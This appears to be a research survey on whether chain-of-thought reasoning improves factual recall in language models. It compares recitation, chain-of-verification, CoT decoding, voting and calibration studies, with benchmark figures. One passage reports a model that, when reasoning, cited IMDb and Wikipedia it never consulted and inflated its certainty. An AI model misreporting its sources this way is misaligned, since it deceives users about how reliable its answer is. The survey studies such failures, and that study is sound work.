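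Multiple-choice tests can also hide the harm from reasoning prompts. A model that picks from a list cannot make up a name, and these tests score declining to answer the same as a wrong answer, so they don't measure whether reasoning makes a model more willing to guess. A model could gain 2 points on MMLU with a reasoning prompt and still give many more false answers to open questions.

Reasoning also uses more computation than a direct answer. On StrategyQA, GPT-4o's answer began on average at character 8 of a direct response and character 1,033 of a response with reasoning. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several direct prompts. They therefore do not count the 0.7-point difference across the 11 other categories in their survey as a success for reasoning.

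All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model in the current sense. The prompt determined whether they wrote out steps, so the comparison cleanly separates answers with written reasoning from answers without it. Reasoning models write out steps without being asked, and telling them to answer immediately may change only the visible reply, so testing them requires a way to turn off the reasoning itself.

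### Questions that need several facts

To answer "In what year was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", a model needs to know that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* and that she was born in 1797. A model that answers directly has to produce "1797" without first writing her name. With reasoning, the model writes her name first and can then use it to recall her birth year. Balesni and colleagues found that when models had learned invented facts separately, they could combine them only with written reasoning.

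Models fail less completely on real facts. In 2022, Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the models often answered each step correctly but got the combined question wrong. They called this the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it more exactly. If $f$ takes a book to its author and $g$ takes a person to their year of birth, the gap is the proportion of examples for which the model gets both $x \to f(x)$ and $f(x) \to g(f(x))$ right but $x \to g(f(x))$ wrong.

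As an invented example, suppose a model is asked about 100 books. For 60 of them, it can name the author and, when asked separately, give that author's birth year. When a single question asks for the birth year of the book's author, it answers correctly for only 40 of those 60, a gap of 20 questions. Written reasoning has the best chance of helping with those 20, because the model knows both facts but failed to connect them. Reasoning can help less with the 40 books for which the model lacks at least one of the facts.

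*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* repeated the test with newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and confirmed the gap on a wider set of tasks. In one task, the models had to give the birth year of a book's author, and in another, the capital of the country a park is in. They saw a few example pairs of inputs and outputs and had to complete the next pair, so they answered without writing the intermediate step.

 

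Of the datasets Sprague and colleagues used, StrategyQA comes closest to testing questions that require several facts from memory. They found that reasoning gave a consistent gain on it in 10 of the 14 models, with an average gain of about 4 points across all 14. The strongest models gained least. GPT-4o scored 85.5% without reasoning and 84.5% with it, while the smallest Llama 3.1 model rose from 68.6% to 73.7%. We would expect this pattern if stronger models have a smaller compositionality gap on familiar facts, but StrategyQA has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen some of its questions in training.

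Reasoning brought no overall gain on MuSiQue, which has multi-hop questions with short written answers. Six models did better with reasoning and eight did worse. GPT-4o rose from 70.1% to 73.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 70.4% to 66.9%, and the larger Qwen 2 model fell from 69.0% to 56.3%. MuSiQue began as a reading test in which each question comes with paragraphs of text, and the high scores suggest that the models had those paragraphs. If so, they had little to recall, and the result may not contradict the idea that reasoning helps with multi-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues' models could also combine two facts without written reasoning when both were in the prompt.

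### Invented facts in the reasoning

When a model has to supply the facts itself, its reasoning often goes wrong on the facts. *ReAct* (2022) introduced a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up, and compared it with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Both methods used the 540-billion-weight PaLM on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. The researchers randomly sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each method and labelled them by hand.

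Made-up facts or steps caused 56% of the failures with ordinary reasoning and none of the labelled failures with lookups. Of the correct answers with ordinary reasoning, 14% were false positives, which the researchers also attributed to made-up facts or steps. A score based only on final answers would count these as successes.

The percentages are rough, because each group had only 50 examples: 56% is 28 answers and 14% is 7. The experiment also didn't label any direct answers for comparison. A model that doesn't know a fact will probably get the question wrong with either prompt, and reasoning makes the invented fact visible. The labels therefore show where the reasoning went wrong, but not whether it caused the errors. The method with lookups invented fewer facts but scored lower on HotpotQA, with 27.4% against 29.4% for ordinary reasoning. It scored higher only on FEVER, a test of whether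 claims are true, with 60.9%. Because it could consult a source, that result is evidence for looking things up, and only weak evidence about reasoning from memory.

### Reciting a passage first

If the facts are the weak point, a prompt could ask for them instead of deductions. In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) had models write out a relevant passage from memory before answering. They compare this to a student asked for the tenth decimal of pi, who has probably never read that it is 5 but may be able to recite 3.1415926535 and count. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could give birth years only after reciting the month and day.

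The method has three steps:

1. The prompt shows a few questions, each with a passage that helps answer it. The model then writes a similar passage for a new question.
2. The model receives its own passage along with the question and gives an answer.
3. The program repeats this with 20 different passages and takes the most common answer.

The 20 passages can give the same fact in different contexts. For example, the date when Queen Elizabeth II opened London Bridge might appear in an article about the bridge and in another about March 1973. For multi-hop questions, the model writes several passages in a row, so that the second can use a name from the first.

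On Natural Questions, with five examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 28.7% for a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM and from 31.5% to 35.8% for Codex, an OpenAI model. Two smaller models also improved. UL2 gained 4.0 points on Natural Questions and 4.7 on TriviaQA, while OPT gained 2.9 and 3.1. Sun and colleagues treat both tests as single-hop, so these gains can't come from splitting a question into parts.

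These gains may come from the voting, however, because the recited answer had won a vote among 20, while the direct answer was a single attempt. The error analysis for TriviaQA helps separate the effect of recitation from that of voting. For UL2, 45.7% of the individual answers that followed a recited passage were right, compared with 48.7% of direct answers. For OPT, it was 42.6% compared with 45.9%. On average, a single recitation was therefore slightly worse than none, and the vote more than made up the difference. This comparison isn't quite fair to recitation, though, because the program picked the words of each passage partly at random to get 20 different ones, which can introduce errors. A better test would compare 20 recited answers with 20 direct ones.

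The comparison on HotpotQA is more even, because chain-of-thought prompting also got 20 attempts and a vote.

| Exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA (%) | Direct, one attempt | Reasoning, 20 attempts | Recitation, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (62 billion weights) | 20.5 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| UL2 (20 billion) | 17.0 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| OPT (30 billion) | 16.7 | 16.9 | 17.8 |

Recitation did better than reasoning for all three models, although the differences for UL2 and OPT were small. Reasoning barely helped those two even with 20 attempts, and it did slightly worse than direct answering on a score that gives credit for partly matching answers.

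The quality of the passages limited accuracy. On Natural Questions, UL2 scored 10.2% with no passage, 14.2% with its own recitations and 41.0% with the correct Wikipedia passage. UL2 could use the right text when given it, but often couldn't produce that text itself. Codex did better with its own recitations (35.8%) than with the top result of a simple keyword search (33.2%), and better still with the correct passage (49.3%).

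The models did not always take their answers from the passages they recited. On TriviaQA, more than a quarter of the right answers from UL2 and OPT followed a passage that did not contain the answer. The passage may still have helped by making related words more probable, or the model might have given the same answer without it. In 8% to 10% of attempts, the passage contained the right answer but the model gave a wrong one.

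### Checking a draft one fact at a time

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, put the extra writing after a first draft. In one of their examples, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The model proceeds in four steps:

1. It drafts a list, which includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It writes questions to check the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
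3. It answers these questions, and gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It writes a new list that keeps Trump and drops the other two.

The model uses no search engine or other outside source, so everything in the third step comes from the same weights that produced the mistakes in the first. The method can work only if the model answers the separate checking questions more accurately than it wrote the list. On a set of questions of this type, about 17% of the names in the draft lists were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly.

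The reversal curse is a plausible explanation. To write the list, the model has to go from a city to the people born there, but biographies usually name the person first and the birthplace second, which is also the order in the checking question. The model can work around the problem by generating candidates and then testing each one in the easier direction, though this can't find a politician the model never proposes.

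Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on 56 list questions built from Wikidata, using Llama, a Meta model with 65 billion weights. They also tested ordinary "Let's think step by step" prompting, but on a different model, Llama 2 Chat, which has 70 billion weights.

| Names per list (average) | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, direct | 0.55 | 3.93 | 12% |
| Llama 2 Chat, step by step | 0.75 | 8.92 | 8% |
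| Llama, direct with examples | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Llama, draft checked in separate prompts | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |

Step-by-step prompting produced slightly more right names and more than twice as many wrong ones. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, because a separate program picked out the names in the Llama 2 responses and could have counted some that appeared in the reasoning but not as answers. On a second set of lists, with harder questions such as one asking for Mexican animated horror films, step-by-step prompting gave fewer right names and more wrong ones.

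By contrast, checking removed about three quarters of the wrong names and about a third of the right ones. If each right name earns 1 point and each wrong one loses $p$ points, the checked list scores higher whenever $p$ is more than about 0.09, so checking is worthwhile for nearly anyone who minds false answers at all.

The model's final lists were more accurate when it answered the checking questions without its draft in the prompt. 36% of the names were right when a separate prompt contained only the questions, compared with 29% when the model wrote the questions and answers in one go, following the draft. A model tends to repeat a mistake that is already in its context. Ordinary chains of thought have the same disadvantage, since each new sentence depends on the ones before it. On the harder lists, open questions also worked better than yes/no questions. In some examples, the model tended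 to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained.

The method also helped with 418 closed-book questions that have several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when. The share of the model's answers that were correct rose from 40% to 50%, and the share of all the correct answers that it found rose from 38% to 46%. Deleting doubtful items could not have caused the second increase, so the extra questions at least sometimes led the model to facts that its first answer had missed.

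Dhuliawala and colleagues scored biographies with an automatic checker that looks up each claim in retrieved documents. When Llama did not check its own drafts, its biographies contained 16.6 facts on average, and the checker found support for 55.9% of them. The most thorough version of the method, in which a further prompt compares each answer with the draft, gave 12.3 facts, of which 71.4% had support. The number of supported facts per biography therefore stayed at about 9, while the number of unsupported ones fell from about 7 to 3.5. Step-by-step prompting barely changed the supported share for Llama 2 Chat, which was 41.1% with it and 41.3% without.

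These results are from 2023, and the checked answers used many more prompts than the direct ones, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current models. Checking still helps only when a model has stored a fact but left it out of the draft or got it wrong, because asking again about a fact that isn't in the weights produces another guess. For very rare facts, PerplexityAI, which searches for documents, did better than Llama with checking, although Llama did better on more common facts.

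Later methods deal with this in two ways. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has the model answer the checking questions from retrieved documents, and retrieves more when the model's confidence is low. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses only the model's own memory, but trains it to answer a reworded question separately, answer the original again, and decline to answer if its two answers to the original disagree.

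## Changing how answers are sampled

CoT decoding and self-consistency change how the tokens of an answer are picked, without changing the prompt. Neither method uses an outside source. CoT decoding relies on how confident the model is in an answer, and self-consistency relies on how often the answer recurs across samples. Their value for factual questions therefore depends on whether confident or recurring answers tend to be true.

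### Branching on the first token

If a model has had no training beyond predicting text, it tends to answer a question immediately. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found that reasoning often appears anyway if the response starts with a less probable token. Their method, CoT decoding, has four steps:

1. The program takes the ten most probable first tokens, where greedy decoding would take only one.
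2. It continues from each of them with greedy decoding, which gives ten complete responses, or paths.
3. It finds the answer in each path. In maths problems this is the last number. Another option is to add "So the answer is" and match what the model writes next against the path.
4. It scores the model's confidence in each answer. It then returns the answer from the path with the highest score, or adds up the scores for each distinct answer and returns the one with the highest total.

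The score for path $k$ is the average gap between the two most probable tokens at each position in the answer:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{t \in A_k} \left[\, p(x_t^1 \mid x_{<t}) - p(x_t^2 \mid x_{<t}) \,\right]$$

Here $A_k$ is the set of token positions in the answer, $x_t^1$ and $x_t^2$ are the two most probable tokens at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before position $t$. For example, a model might answer "60" as two tokens. It gives "6" a probability of 0.41 and the second most probable token 0.35, then gives "0" a probability of 0.52 and the second most probable token 0.46. Both gaps are 0.06, so $\Delta$ is 0.06, and at each position another token was almost as probable as the one the model wrote.

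One of Wang and Zhou's examples asks for the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. The answer is $64. Four of the paths they print give $60 with no working, and their scores are between 0.029 and 0.058. A fifth path, which starts from the tenth most probable token, works through the discount and reaches $64 with a score of 0.994. A simple vote among these five paths would return $60, but adding up the scores for each answer returns $64, which totals 0.99 against 0.18 for $60.

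The table shows the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and the large version of Google's PaLM 2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| GSM8K accuracy (%), Wang and Zhou | Mistral 7B | PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Vote among 10 samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| CoT decoding | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Reasoning prompt, greedy decoding | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Reasoning prompt, vote among 10 samples | 39.4 | 85.3 |
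| Reasoning prompt and CoT decoding (scores added up) | 48.4 | 87.0 |

With ordinary random sampling, models usually still answer immediately, which is why voting helps so little without a reasoning prompt. On PaLM 2, however, the prompt "Let's think step by step" did better than CoT decoding with about a tenth of the computation. CoT decoding matters more as evidence that models can already reason without being prompted to. It also helps less with models trained to follow instructions, which write out steps more often. It raised the GSM8K score of the instruction-tuned version of Mistral by 7.0 points, less than half the gain for the original model.

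### Even and odd birth years

In their most factual test, Wang and Zhou ask models whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year. Allen-Zhu and Li had already found this question hard for models that answer immediately. Wang and Zhou print these paths for Nicolas Cage.

| Rank of first token | PaLM 2's response | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year. | 0.117 |
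| 2 | Even | 0.207 |
| 3 | Odd | 0.198 |
| 4 | 1964, an even year. | 0.949 |
| 5 | He was born in an even year. | 0.0 |
| 8 | Cage was born in 1964, an even year. | 0.978 |

The greedy answer is wrong. Both paths that state the year get it right and score far higher than the rest. The scores add up to 2.13 for "even" and 0.32 for "odd".

On questions about 100 celebrities, PaLM 2 Large was right 57% of the time with greedy decoding and 95% with CoT decoding. Choosing the path with the highest overall probability did no better than greedy decoding, whether or not that probability was adjusted for length (57% and 55%). Larger versions of PaLM 2 did no better than smaller ones with greedy decoding, but they were nearly perfect with CoT decoding. CoT decoding also raised Mistral 7B from 35% to 66%, though part of that gain may come from the format of the answers, since 35% is well below chance.

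This large improvement on a question about real people came without any reasoning prompt. But as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the improvement was in using a fact rather than recalling it. The names came from Berglund and colleagues' list of top celebrities, and a large model almost certainly has their birth years in its weights.

The score also leaves out the step where a factual error would occur. It measures the model's confidence in "even" once the path contains 1964. If a path gave Cage's birth year as 1963, the model would presumably be just as confident in "odd". In the earlier notation, $\Delta$ depends on $p(a \mid q, c)$, the probability of the answer given the question and the reasoning, and ignores the model's uncertainty when generating $c$. A high score therefore shows that the answer follows from the text before it. That's usually good enough for a celebrity, but it could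 be badly misleading for an obscure footballer whose birth year the model has to guess.

### Answers that aren't numbers

Wang and Zhou acknowledge that exploring ten paths takes more computation than writing one, and that the gap between two tokens' probabilities is a less precise measure when answers are open-ended. They branched only at the first token. Branching later would take much more computation and sometimes comes too late, since a path that starts with "5" is unlikely to reach the right answer. They found that PaLM 2 produced correct chains less reliably when a task needed three or more steps.

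Branching at the first token is awkward for single-hop questions. When someone asks who won an award, many of the probable first tokens begin different names, so the program would collect competing guesses rather than different ways of thinking about the question. Starting with the right token also doesn't guarantee the right name. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes an experiment on questions that models had failed to answer. The researchers altered the models' internal state at the first step, which made 83% to 93% of the responses begin with the correct token. Only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct. That is still a considerable share of failures to recover by changing one token, but the researchers were steering towards a known answer, and a program that branches without knowing the answer has to identify the correct response afterwards.

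Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt the method to free-form answers in *GCoT-Decoding*. They give the example of asking a model what Woodrow Wilson, George W. Bush and James Monroe have in common. One path leads to the answer that they all served as presidents, and another to the answer that each occupied the White House. A program that compares strings counts these as different answers, so their version groups answers by similarity of meaning before adding up the scores. They also found that the most likely first tokens often lead to near-copies of the same mistake. Their program therefore spreads its choices further down the list (the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 8th and so on) and branches again where the model's confidence drops sharply.

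They report consistent gains on free-form questions, but their tests include little that resembles closed-book recall. In the closest test with published accuracy figures, the model must judge whether sentences about sport are plausible, which requires knowing which sport an athlete plays. The original CoT decoding raised accuracy on this test from 61.2% to 68.4% for Google's Gemma 7B, but it barely changed the scores of Mistral 7B (49.6% to 50.6%) and Llama 3.1 8B (51.6% to 51.0%). Wang and Zhou found no gain on the same task with PaLM 2 Large. On GSM8K, CoT decoding roughly doubled the accuracy of all three smaller models.

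In *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025) applied a version of CoT decoding to 500 questions from SQuAD, a reading test that supplies a passage with each question. They used Llama 3.1 8B and grouped its ten answers to each question by meaning. Ordinary sampling gave 1.9 groups on average and CoT decoding gave 5.1. When the answer is a phrase in the passage, most of those extra meanings must be wrong, and exact matches with the reference answer fell from 27.6% to 24.3%. Among the more confident half of the answers, however, agreement with the reference was 0.87 with CoT decoding and 0.77 with ordinary sampling, on a scale from 0 to 1. They write in the abstract that CoT decoding keeps the model's uncertainty over its wording lower, but on SQuAD this measure rose slightly. The results suggest that branching produces more wrong answers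 and that confidence helps to filter them out, at least when the model is given a passage containing the facts.

### Taking a vote

Self-consistency needs no confidence score. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave models a prompt with worked examples, as in ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. They then sampled 40 responses, choosing tokens partly at random, and took the most common final answer. If $a_i$ is the answer in response $i$, the method returns

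$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{40} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

which simply counts how many responses give each answer. The idea is that there are many valid ways to reach the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones.

The best-known gains come from Codex, the OpenAI model that Sun and colleagues also used for recitation.

| Accuracy of Codex (%) | One reasoned answer | Vote among 40 | Gain (points) |
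|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 17.9 |
| StrategyQA (several facts, yes or no) | 73.4 | 79.8 | 6.4 |
| ARC, hard set (school science) | 83.6 | 87.5 | 3.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0 | 81.5 | 2.5 |

Both columns include written reasoning, so the gains come from voting. As with reasoning prompts, maths benefits most. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting votes by the probability PaLM assigned to each response, adjusted for length. This made no real difference on GSM8K (74.1% compared with 74.4% for a plain vote), because PaLM assigned nearly the same probability to right and wrong responses.

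Adding more samples to a vote makes the model's most probable answer more likely to win, whether or not it's true. For example, the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, but many people assume this happens in summer, and a model may have learned the same mistake. If 40% of its responses say January and 60% say July, a single response is right 40% of the time. A vote among 5 responses is right about 32% of the time, a vote among 15 about 21%, and a vote among 41 only about 10%.

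Now suppose the model names the right winner of an obscure award in 30% of its responses and each of 14 wrong names in 5%. Each response is more likely to be wrong than in the first example, but a vote among 40 responses will almost always be right, because no wrong name gets more than a few votes. Voting therefore works well when the model's wrong guesses are scattered, but badly when they repeat a popular myth.

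This also limits how much voting can help with simple recall. If a model answers directly, greedy decoding usually returns its most probable answer, and a vote among direct answers will mostly return the same one. Voting can help more when the text before the answer varies, as it did with Sun and colleagues' recited passages.

Hard questions can have the same effect as misconceptions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) defines a problem as backfiring when a vote among 64 responses has lower expected accuracy than a single response. Most problems in GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, backfired. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports shares of 56.6% and 65.7% for the two models tested. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty over individual tokens could predict which problems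 would backfire.

Althoubi then tested whether reasoning makes the problem worse. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem in each mode from models with 8 and 32 billion weights, on three sets of maths problems and two of multiple-choice questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model had reasoned. For the smaller model on GPQA-Diamond, the probability rose from 65% to 77%. A reader who relies on agreement between answers will therefore find a model's mistakes harder to spot when it reasons.

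Voting stayed at least as useful overall, because the models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, but much of that drop came from maths. If reasoning made wrong answers to factual questions agree more without making many of them right, little would offset the harm to voting.

### Votes on closed-book questions

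Zhao and colleagues tested voting on questions where it should help least. They ran five reasoning models on 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, and compared single responses with votes among 5, 10 and 15 responses.

Accuracy hardly improved with more responses. OpenAI's o3-mini got the same share right with 15 responses as with one. GPT-5 mini and a 14-billion-weight model that DeepSeek derived from Qwen gained about 1 point on SimpleQA from the first five responses and nothing from the next ten. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash improved steadily, and it gained 4 points on SimpleQA with 15 times the computation. We would expect roughly this pattern if the missing facts were not in the models' weights.

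The wrong-answer rate fell in every model, by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 points for the DeepSeek model. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that a model got wrong with a single response but not with a vote among 15. The table shows how many of these the vote got right. The model abstained on the rest.

| Share of removed errors that became right answers (%) | SimpleQA | FACTS Parametric |
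|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| o3-mini | 20.4 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 7.4 | 1.4 |

A vote could produce abstentions when a model's guesses disagree. If the model answers "I don't know" in 6 of 15 responses and gives a different year in each of the other 9, then "I don't know" wins with 6 votes to 1 for each year. A single response would have been a guess 60% of the time. The table leaves out right answers that the vote overturned, and these may help explain why total accuracy rose so little.

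Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception, especially on FACTS Parametric. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may know more of these facts, or that a Google model may do better on questions that resemble web searches. Either way, its first answer must often have been wrong when most of its other answers were right, so voting can recover some stored facts.

Voting is thus a decent way to reduce false answers, though it takes much more computation than answering once. With voting, GPT-5 mini gave slightly more right answers and its rate of wrong answers fell by 8 points, which is better under any scoring rule that penalises errors. A right answer can still lose the vote if most of the 15 samples agree on another answer. Researchers count such cases with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. Some have tried to pick out the right response by checking the facts in each response's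 reasoning.

### Confidence after reasoning

Wang and Zhou used confidence to tell paths with reasoning from paths without it. In 88 of the first 100 GSM8K problems, the path with the most confident answer contained reasoning. When every response contains reasoning, confidence must instead be used to tell true answers from false ones, which is harder.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, examined this with three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. They first measured how well the probability of the chosen option separates right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% if the probabilities are random and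 100% if they separate the answers perfectly.

For Llama on the hard ARC set, a reasoning prompt raised accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered AUROC from 86.0% to 77.4%. On MMLU, AUROC fell from 80.0% to 76.1%, and the model's uncertainty over the options fell by more than half. DeepSeek's reasoning model was less accurate than Llama but more certain of its answers. Wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones when the models answered without reasoning, but reasoning nearly eliminated this difference.

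These figures need some caution because Llama's accuracy of 91.6% on MMLU with reasoning is far above what other researchers get from a model of its size. AUROC may also fall partly because reasoning corrects the easy mistakes. If the remaining errors are answers in which the model already had high confidence, they will be harder to detect even if reasoning didn't change that confidence.

Cheng and colleagues' main experiment is closer to factual recall. It covers TriviaQA, PopQA (questions about people and things, many of them obscure), the question-answering part of a test called HaluEval, and news summaries. They added a larger Llama model, three kinds of reasoning prompt and eight methods for detecting false answers. The methods work in several ways:

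- Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words.
- In-Context Sharpness and two scores from a method called LLM-Check use the model's internal activity.
- Verbalized Certainty asks the model how sure it is.
- EigenScore and two versions of SelfCheckGPT compare several sampled answers to the same question.

AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations (57%), and detection stayed as good or improved in the rest. The result depends heavily on how the researchers decided which answers were wrong. If we add up the table's counts for the three sets of factual questions, which cover seven of the eight methods, AUROC fell in 162 of 252 cases (64%) when the researchers compared the text of the answers with the answer key, and in 127 (50%) when they compared the meaning. Wordy answers can fail a text match without being wrong, so the case that reasoning hides factual errors is weaker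 than the paper's title suggests.

Under one reasoning prompt, a model gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film and cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", which it had not consulted. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in only 3 of 15 samples for one detection method and 1 of 20 for another. The disagreement among samples showed that something was wrong, but a vote would hardly have found the right title. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on several samples hold up best, though these methods don't help when every sample repeats the same error. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which a disagreement-based detector had an AUROC of 88% on errors that varied between samples and 46% on those that didn't.

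The extra confidence probably arises because the model uses its own reasoning as evidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models that answer questions about images reasoned and answered, then did both again with their earlier text still in context. After one round, the probability of a model's answer rose to nearly 100%. In single responses to questions that need outside knowledge, the more often the reasoning mentioned the final answer, the more probable that answer became, even when it was wrong.

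None of this contradicts Wang and Zhou's results on maths. If most paths contain no reasoning, choosing those with high confidence scores picks out the few that do, and these are usually better. Althoubi's results suggest that confidence adds little once all responses contain reasoning. In 280 comparisons, covering seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, eight models and five tests, weighting was never reliably better than a plain majority vote. It changed the answer in only 1.5% of cases. For the smaller Qwen3 model, answers given a high probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) adds that a confidence score can reflect the length of a chain and so be mistaken for a sign of correctness.

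### Predicting when reasoning will help

The probabilities a model gives before any reasoning prompt may be more useful. Liu, Xu and Li (2025) used them in *Token Signature* to predict which tests would benefit from reasoning. They let a model respond freely to each question and recorded the probability of each of the first 50 tokens. These probabilities tended to rise during responses to maths problems and fall during responses to commonsense questions.

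Liu and colleagues average the probabilities over all the questions in a test and compute the rank correlation between probability and position:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad n = 50$$

where $d_t$ is the difference between a token's rank by probability and its rank by position. If $\rho$ is above zero, they predict that reasoning will raise accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise they predict that it won't. For a small Llama model with 3 billion weights, $\rho$ was 0.21 on GSM8K, where reasoning added 64 points, and −0.39 on StrategyQA, where it cost 13 points.

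Across 14 tests and four small models, the prediction was right 89.2% of the time. Predictions made by computing the correlation for each question separately and then averaging were right only 69.6% of the time. For the 3-billion-weight Llama model, though, a simple rule of thumb would have done almost as well as the method. The method was right on 13 of the 14 tests, while predicting that reasoning helps only with maths and logic would have been right on 12.

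They also used the correlation to choose between a direct and a reasoned answer for each question, after fitting the method to 50 questions from each test. On StrategyQA, the four small models averaged 78.3% with direct answers, 75.0% with reasoning and 79.5% with the choice. Over all the tests, the method used 39% fewer tokens than always reasoning. Liu and colleagues also wanted a version for commercial models that don't reveal these probabilities, so they had the small models vote on whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini should use reasoning. This worked less well. On StrategyQA the vote nearly always picked direct answers, and the two larger models scored 54.8%, when reasoning would have given 61.8%. Both scores are oddly low, since GPT-4o got about 85% on StrategyQA with either kind of prompt in Sprague and colleagues' tests. The main lesson is that one model may do better answering a question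 directly while another does better with reasoning on the same question.

### Does reasoning improve calibration?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Good calibration would help users even if reasoning didn't make more answers correct, because they would know which answers to check.

Studies from 2025 seem to disagree on this. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compares six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases. Their calibration improved as the reasoning went on and got worse when the researchers removed passages where a model considers alternatives or backtracks. Models without reasoning training also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason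 this way.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), however, reports that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply, especially on questions they get wrong. Asking the models to examine their own reasoning critically improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Both findings can be true, since a reasoning model may be better calibrated than an ordinary one and still lose some of that advantage if it reasons for too long. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also reports that reasoning models were consistently better calibrated on tests that require a lot of reasoning, but less consistently so on factual tests. Small models that had learned to reason by imitating examples were often worse calibrated on facts than ordinary models. One possible explanation is that a model can find a mistake in a calculation by redoing it, but has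 nothing to check a misremembered date against.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested a related skill, judging how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models got 48.7% right, and letting them reason longer made them systematically overconfident. With a search tool, accuracy was 89.3%. Search can find the experts' own assessment, so the gap mostly reflects how much easier it is to look up an answer than to estimate it.

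Developers may be able to train models directly for better calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method in which a model gives its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the question, and training compares this estimate with its success rate over a group of attempts. After reasoning, it estimates how likely its answer is to be right, and training compares this estimate with the result for that answer. The method improved calibration on maths and question answering with little loss of accuracy.

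## Switching reasoning on and off in the same model

Turning reasoning on and off in a hybrid model is a cleaner test of its effect than comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o, because those two models also differ in their training. The hybrid model uses the same weights in both modes, so the stored facts are identical, and any difference must come from how well the model recalls or uses them.

The switch is often a piece of text. Qwen3 models write their reasoning between two markers before the answer, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. To turn reasoning off, the program puts the two markers in the prompt with nothing between them, and the model continues with the answer. Some commercial models have an effort setting or a token budget instead.

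### Missing facts and lost facts

Suppose a model can't answer a question about where the band Oasis played their first show. It may never have stored the answer (the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester), or it may have stored it and failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built WikiProfile, a test with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, to tell these cases apart. They tested 13 models with reasoning on and off, and sampled eight answers to every question.

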